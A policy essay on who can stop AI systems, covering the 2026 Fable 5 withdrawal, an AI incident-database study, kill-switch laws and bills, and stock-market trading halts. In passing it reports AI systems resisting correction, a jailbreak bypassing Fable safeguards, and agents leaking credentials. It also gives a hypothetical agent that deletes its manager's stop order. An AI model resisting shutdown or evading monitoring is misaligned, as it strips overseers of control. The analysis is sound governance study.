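Governability in the fuller sense also requires that whoever can stop a system be answerable for how they use that power. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) tests whether people are answerable by asking whether others can see what they did, a competent body can make them justify it, and that body can impose consequences.

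A system may also be governable by one party but not by another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that control always depends on who holds it and at what level. The vendor that rents out the building firm's agent may be able to govern it fully while the firm can't.

### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. Control means practical measures that act before or during an action to prevent a failure, such as the bank's €5,000 limit. Oversight means reviewing what has already happened, as the bookkeeper does in the monthly check of the ledger, or setting the policy under which the system works.

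A stop is a control, but oversight often triggers it, such as when a monitor detects an unusual pattern and alerts a person. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to a control. For example, a bookkeeper who sees duplicate payments going out at midnight but can't reach the vendor has oversight without control.

Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge each case as it comes up. Engineers can define every situation a fuel injector will meet, so it runs safely without a supervisor. An agent that reads strangers' emails will meet situations nobody listed, and it may act too fast for a person to judge them. Requiring a person to approve each action doesn't necessarily help. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose job is to approve what the computer has already decided provides only the appearance of oversight. Perez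 cites Ben Green's review of 41 human oversight policies, which concluded that the policies made the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are easy for an escalator. Anyone who sees a trapped rider may press the stop button, and they need no training to know they should.

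In an oil refinery, the worker who notices a leak may not have the authority to shut the unit down. US federal rules leave emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, and other workers have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge, and to let that operator order one.

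Evidence doesn't help if people misread it. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, staff attributed several pressure alarms to a familiar fault in the pipework. A gas release had caused the alarms, and it killed four workers. Even clear evidence and a clear rule may not be enough. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but according to research that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time.

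An AI developer usually knows the most about its model and also earns money while the model runs. Banks and hospitals that use the model may see harm first, but they can't inspect the model and can suspend only their own use of it. Perez therefore wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to examine models and challenge the developer's findings. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as an employee and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, but only voluntarily.

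### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed on nearly all of these questions. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable's filters diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

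Late in the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person, wherever located, "until further notice". Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so that night it withdrew both models from everyone, which went much further than the letter required.

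The government worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, Fortune (2026) reports. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to do so, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Since Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, a broad bypass would have given the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. If officials had waited for an actual attack before acting, they would have acted too late.

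Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique for bypassing the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

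The authority for the order was also questionable. The Commerce Department used a procedure in export law for telling a single company that it needs a licence. A Harvard Law Review blog essay notes that it is unsettled whether a developer "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

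Two weeks after the first letter, a second let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again because Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

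The evidence that has come out since mostly supports Anthropic's view of the size of the danger. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The order did improve the safeguards. Anthropic's new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government could perhaps have got the same filter by asking for it while the model stayed available.

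A regulator can still be right to act before it has proof. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, but it had two crashes as evidence and it published its order. The Commerce Department sent its order as a private letter with no end date and disclosed no specific finding. It may have had good reason to keep the details of a bypass secret, but without any stated finding, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or, as Anthropic believed, a misunderstanding. Officials did have to explain themselves to Congress, but only in July, when the models were already back.

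### A study of recorded incidents

The Fable withdrawal was unusual because somebody intervened before any known harm. To find out what usually happens, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the classification scheme and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models read the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports about it. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of the 1,400 incidents, which left 1,213.

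For each case, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241:

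- the company responsible withdrew or suspended the system in 76, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began producing racist posts
- a government agency ordered the stop in 58
- a court did so in 41
- a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34
- a technical mechanism built into the system stopped it in 32

Built-in mechanisms, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were therefore the rarest kind of stop.

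The models also assessed whether a stop would have been feasible, and they classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel it, and 126 lacked the technology. The balance depends heavily on the kind of harm and on the system's autonomy, as these figures from Perez show.

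| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| System not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| System assisting a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent acting with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

For agents, the usual problem was that nobody had built a way to stop them in time. But Perez's definition of an agent includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agents that lacked the technology, only six were software agents, while 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and one was another kind of system. A car that fails to recognise a lorry needs better sensors or software, whereas a bank can already cancel a payment agent's token. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about agents like the building firm's.

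People stopped the more autonomous systems more often, halting 32% of agents, compared with 23% of systems that assist a decision and 18% of the rest. People may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous, and the data don't show which. Very few systems resisted being stopped. Perez found two: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

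### How far to trust the figures

Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. That sounds high, but when most incidents involve no stop, two coders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed on about 63% of incidents by chance. They agreed on about 80%, which is 17 of the 37 percentage points possible above chance. Kappa was 0.47 on whether AI was central to the harm and 0.32 on whether a stop was feasible, where the models agreed only 60% of the time. Perez also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

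The finding that most incidents involved no stop holds despite these doubts. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 83% involved no stop. Perez also decided the remaining borderline cases against the study's thesis, and deciding them in its favor would raise the study's figure from 80% to 86%.

But the 80% is a share of reported incidents. People seldom report a failure that someone caught early, so the database probably leaves out many successful stops. It includes near harms, which should capture some of them, but nobody knows how many. A firm therefore can't use the 80% to estimate how likely it is to catch its own agent's mistakes.

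The split between missing authority and missing technology is less well supported. Perez gives no figure for agreement between the models on it, and it depends on a rule about AI-made content. When people spread deepfakes or fabricated media through platforms, the rule classifies the gap as legal, because the main things missing are a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But the same scheme also describes reliable screening of such content beforehand as technically infeasible, so many of these gaps could just as well be called technical.

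Perez tests the rule by reversing the 78 cases it settled after the models disagreed. Counting them all as technical lowers authority's share of the gaps from 80% to 68%. This test is too mild, because the models also applied the rule. Both cited it in their reasons for 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Excluding those leaves 257 cases of missing authority and 126 of missing technology, about two to one. At least one model cited the rule in 404 cases, and excluding those leaves only 102 cases of missing authority, fewer than the 126 of missing technology. The citation counts come from a keyword search and may be too high, and some of these cases would probably have counted as legal even without the rule. Still, the 80% figure largely reflects deepfakes and similar content.

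"Missing authority" can also mislead, because the company running a harmful system could often have switched it off, but nobody else could force the company to do so. The models disagreed about whether to count such a stop as available or absent in 273 of the 972 incidents. In those cases, there was no duty on the company to stop the system, or no outsider with the power to compel it.

### One holder or many

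If outsiders need the power to compel a stop, a government could give it to one body or to many. A single body could order halts at the model, the servers and the bank in the right sequence, and check that each had worked. Perez cautions that this body would still have to keep in contact with every firm, and that coordinating them all from one office might overwhelm it.

The greater danger is abuse. Whoever held the power to order a stop could shut off a competitor's product, or the systems a newspaper relies on in the week before an election. The threat alone might make a company obey. Anyone who stole the holder's credentials could do the same damage. Rost applies a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that nobody should have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. By this test, an unchecked power to order a stop is objectionable even if its holder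 never misuses it, and the remedy is to let those affected challenge and overturn its use.

The Commerce Department may well have acted in good faith in June, but a department that wanted to punish Anthropic could have sent the same letter. Tech Policy Press describes the episode as the latest dispute between the company and the Trump administration. Governments can also get what they want without an order. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest.

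Giving several bodies the power to order a stop protects against a holder who abuses it or is slow to use it. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator on 12 March. The FAA, Boeing's home regulator, followed on 13 March, the last of the main aviation authorities to act. If the FAA's decision had bound every country, the aircraft would have flown in China for two more days.

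The drawback of letting more people stop a system is that some may do so for no good reason. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority feared pranks, so it didn't publicise the stop buttons on its escalators until clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

Requiring two people to agree can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that on a day when the building firm's agent misbehaves, each of five employees has a 60% chance of noticing and wanting to stop it, and that on a normal day each has a 1% chance of wanting to stop it by mistake. If they judge independently, the results are:

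| Who can stop the agent | Chance of stopping a misbehaving agent | Chance of a mistaken stop on a normal day |
|---|---|---|
| One named employee | 60% | 1% |
| Any one of the five | 99% | 5% |
| Any two of the five together | 91% | 0.1% |

Letting any two of five employees pause the agent works better on both counts than giving that power to one person. The real gain would be smaller because people copy one another, as the riders who walked past the man on the escalator may have done. Finding a second person also takes time, so the firm could let any one employee pause the agent for an hour and require two to extend the pause. A mistake or a prank would stop the agent for an hour. One person could keep it off longer only by pausing it repeatedly, which the others would notice.

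Governments could grade their own powers in a similar way. Perez would let the agency that supervises a system order cloud companies and other infrastructure firms to interrupt an AI agent's activity to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to name the activity, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could have it reviewed promptly. The expiry date would put the burden on the agency to justify continuing, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate the end of an order that had no expiry date.

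Court review is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt because the ruling covered only the first order. By then rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

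## Laws and bills that require or permit a stop

The Interior Department halted drilling under laws written for offshore oil. Few countries have comparable laws for AI. Of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning that they let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require developers to build in the ability to halt. The other 33 don't mention halting or only recommend it.

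Four of the seven measures apply to a service or someone's right to use it, and leave the underlying system running. California's AI Transparency Act, operative since August 2026, requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made. The licensee must then stop using the system. Two Chinese measures let regulators suspend a service, mostly after a company has refused to correct a violation. The newer one, on chatbots that imitate people, also requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. Korea's AI Framework Act lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

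Only the EU's AI Act, Korea's older Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence provide a way to stop a system in operation. In the company policies surveyed, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding models under certain conditions, but not to being able to halt a model already in use.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems used in sensitive fields such as education, recruitment and the courts. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The table shows who may act under each provision.

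| Article | Who acts | Trigger | Action | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The deployer's human overseer, with a stop function the provider must supply | The overseer's judgement | Interrupt the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20(1) | Provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
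| 79 | National authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Require correction, withdrawal or recall | August 2026 |
| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system obeys the Act but still presents a risk | Require measures that remove the risk | August 2026 |
| 83 | National authority | Persistent formal faults, such as missing documents | Restrict, prohibit or recall the system | August 2026 |
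| 93(1)(c) | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | August 2026 |

In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields and to 2 August 2028 for those in products, so no company has to supply the Act's stop function yet. National authorities already have their powers but few grounds to use them, because most of the rules that a high-risk system could break don't apply yet. The Commission's power over general-purpose models, which can underlie many different systems, is in force. A developer that ignores a request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

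No public authority may use the stop function itself. An authority's closest equivalent is a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system already in use. But the company can have up to 15 working days to comply, which is too long when an agent is emptying a bank account.

The deployer's duty to suspend use is faster but depends on what the deployer knows. It applies when the system poses a risk even if people follow the instructions, which the provider writes. Perez points out that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find such risks. When one deployer suspends use, the provider's other customers can keep using the system.

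Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but the technical help it owes the new provider under the Act is meant for proving compliance, not for stopping the system.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties are also postponed. Perez notes that the Act specifies who must inform whom after a problem, but not the order in which they must act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

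### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's provision, Article 60, dates from 2020. It allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" from a company that develops, uses or provides the technology, if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Unlike the EU deployer's duty, this power doesn't depend on the company's own view of the risk, and officials can use it before anyone is hurt.

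However, the same article only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company that never built one might cite that as its good cause. Since any agency may make the request, two agencies could each wait for the other. The power also wouldn't cover the building firm's duplicate payments, which don't threaten anyone's life or body.

Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026. Under Article 12, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix the system. State agencies can require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law surveyed.

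Under Vietnam's law, the authority can have an AI system suspended only after an incident has happened. A temporary exception covers systems that were running before the law took effect, which have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authority can have such a system suspended before any incident if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm.

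### American law before the kill switch bill

No American AI law gives an official the power to halt a running system. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 relied on export controls instead. An executive order that President Trump signed a week earlier set up voluntary government access to new models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September recommends internal controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

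California came closest to adopting a shutdown law with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

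On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals to require one. A governor's order directs state agencies, while a new duty on private developers would normally need a statute. The order therefore pursues one of SB 1047's aims but doesn't replace the obligation Newsom vetoed.

A narrower Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, concerned companion chatbots. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill didn't become law. Twelve states require such chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the conversation to end.

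### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to Perez, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9917, is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to take four measures:

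- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also mentions throttling. The bill tells the department only to consider requiring it, along with other mild steps such as disabling one capability or moving work to a backup system.

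The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check this by audit or inspection.

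A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. So if an order came at noon on a Monday, the company might have to wait until the following Monday for an answer. A company that earned $500 million a year from the system would lose about $9.6 million in revenue during a week's shutdown. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

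A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. This would deter a company near the revenue threshold, but the owner of a system that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming.

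The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

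The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and another company's servers are not one. The unreleased model is a bigger obstacle, because the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others. The bill might therefore not have applied to the intrusion, which preceded it by days.

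In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair that month, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January. Otherwise its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Other bills in Congress

Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a separate AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues also count a Senate bill, S. 5417, among the kill switch proposals. Congress has not enacted either bill.

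Three broader proposals, none of them law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from adding new obligations on incident reporting and audits, but an outline that its co-sponsor Lori Trahan published on 19 November would keep more protective state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

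Blocking a dangerous model before release could prevent some emergencies. But a model that passes every evaluation can still be used in an agent with a badly chosen limit on its bank transactions, and stopping that agent requires a separate power to intervene after release.

### Who has to report an incident

A government can order a stop only if it knows something is wrong. Several laws require companies to report incidents, but the office that receives the report often can't act on it.

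| Law or bill | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority | Yes, through a recall |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
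| Vietnam's AI law | Promptly | State AI authority | Yes |
| H.R. 9917, if enacted | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Yes |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York also require the company to disclose it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. Under both laws, incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Neither law specifies what the authority should do with the report.

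The reporting deadlines are too long for officials to stop an incident in progress, so someone closer to the system has to do it. Fifteen days is about 830 times the 26 minutes OpenAI's agents needed to start sharing Hugging Face's credentials. The reports can still help officials learn from a failure and prevent the next one.

### One incident under two laws

Suppose the building firm also uses an agent to screen job applicants. It rents the agent from a small vendor, which built it on a large American developer's model. One Friday evening the agent starts rejecting every applicant over fifty and emailing them the decision. The office manager orders it to stop, but the agent deletes the order from its task list and continues.

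If this happens in 2028, the EU's postponed duties will apply, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The vendor must have supplied a stop function that works independently of the agent's task list, or at least one that halts the agent. The manager uses it and the agent stops. Rejections already in the email provider's queue still go out, because the Act does not require the provider to hold them. If the stop function fails, the manager has good grounds for a complaint against the vendor but cannot call an official with the power to halt the agent that night.

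The firm must suspend its use of the agent and inform the vendor and the national authority. The authority can then require the vendor to recall the agent, and may allow up to three weeks for this. Until then, other firms may keep using the agent. The Commission could require the developer to withdraw the underlying model, but is unlikely to take it away from millions of people because of one vendor's product. If the same thing happens in December 2026, the Act doesn't guarantee the manager a stop function.

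If the firm were in Ohio and Congress had passed H.R. 9917, the bill would cover the developer but not the firm, and probably not the vendor. A lawyer told TechTarget that few companies will reach the $500 million threshold, which should reassure everyday deployers. The rejections would cause far less harm than ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but deleting the order would probably count as interfering with a shutdown instruction.

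The developer must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, but nobody has to tell the developer. If the secretary finds out anyway, the secretary could order the developer to suspend the vendor's account. That would stop the agent, unless its program can switch to another company's model. The secretary couldn't order the vendor, the email provider or the cloud operator to do anything, and suspending the account wouldn't undo the emails already sent to rejected applicants.

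The firm's payment agent pays suppliers, which isn't a high-risk use under the EU Act. The €370,000 loss is far too small to fall under the American bill unless the agent also resisted a stop or escaped control.

If a company refused to cooperate, officials might want to cut the power instead. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do this quickly, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The German broadcaster DW observes that the Kill Switch Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The Act's fines and inspections would give companies a reason to cooperate, but the government would have no means of shutting down a system itself.

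### Unclear triggers and wrongful stops

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 partly answers the first two questions by naming the official and listing the measures, but it is much weaker on when a shutdown would be justified.

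The definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum level of harm. A determined official could say that Anthropic's vending-machine agent was pursuing an unintended goal when it handed out discounts. Nearly any widely used model probably does something similar every week, so the main limit on the secretary would be the requirement that an order be proportionate. Yet the secretary couldn't issue an emergency order before an incident, even with strong evidence that one was imminent. Korea's test of imminent harm handles timing better, though a version for AI agents should also cover large financial losses.

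The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A wrongful or badly planned shutdown could do serious damage if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not when it issues emergency orders. Applying that requirement to emergency orders, and adding an expiry date, would meet much of the objection with little downside.

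Wrongful stops could also happen without the bill, and even a flawed statute could give companies more protection than they have now. The government got Fable 5 withdrawn without any law designed for the purpose, and the company had no 48-hour petition or five-day deadline to rely on.

### Whether one country's switch can matter

The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026). The headline of Hale's report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, means that a British switch wouldn't protect Britain from systems created in the United States.

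This argument is serious for a superintelligent system running on American servers, which a British official could not switch off, but much weaker for the agents British firms use now. Parliament could require British banks to cancel an agent's credentials on request, and British deployers to keep a working stop function, wherever the model runs. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign providers that sell in its market. China likewise grounded the 737 MAX in its own airspace without controlling Boeing's factories.

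## Stopping automated trading in financial markets

Stock markets already have the kind of binding stops that most AI laws lack. Trading programs have long bought and sold without approval for each trade, too fast for any person to follow, so regulators have had to decide who can halt them and how. American and European rules now provide for stops at three points: before an order leaves the broker, while it waits at an exchange, and across the whole market.

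### Limits, cancellations and halts

A pre-trade limit is a check that a computer makes on each order before sending it, much like the bank's €5,000 cap on the building firm's agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made such limits compulsory with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates.

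Suppose a broker gives a fund a limit of $10 million and the fund has already used $9.6 million. The broker's system rejects an order for another $500,000 without anyone having to work out why the fund wants the shares. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer can't loosen them to trade faster. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

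Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to any or all trading venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

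A firm may be unable to cancel its own orders when it needs to. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) therefore requires exchanges to operate their own kill function for use when a member can't delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and a faulty program may send new orders unless someone also disconnects it.

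Market-wide halts apply to all traders, human or automated. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, American markets pause for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., the 7% and 13% thresholds no longer apply.

Individual stocks have their own price bands. If a large company's stock has averaged $100 over the past five minutes and the band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. These halts depend only on prices, so an exchange doesn't need to know whether a program is at fault, or which one.

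### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in one of its programs cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100. An old function in SMARS called Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could still start but would no longer stop when an order was complete.

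In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new scheme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code on all eight of its SMARS servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. As a result, the flag started the new function on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth.

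Knight had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each one, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second.

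Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's monitoring tool didn't display account limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large positions were coming from.

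Disconnecting SMARS would have delayed ordinary customers' orders, since the system handled at least 1% of trading in listed American shares, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. Knight's technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and orders with the reused flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

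When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back, in 74 others. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of trading.

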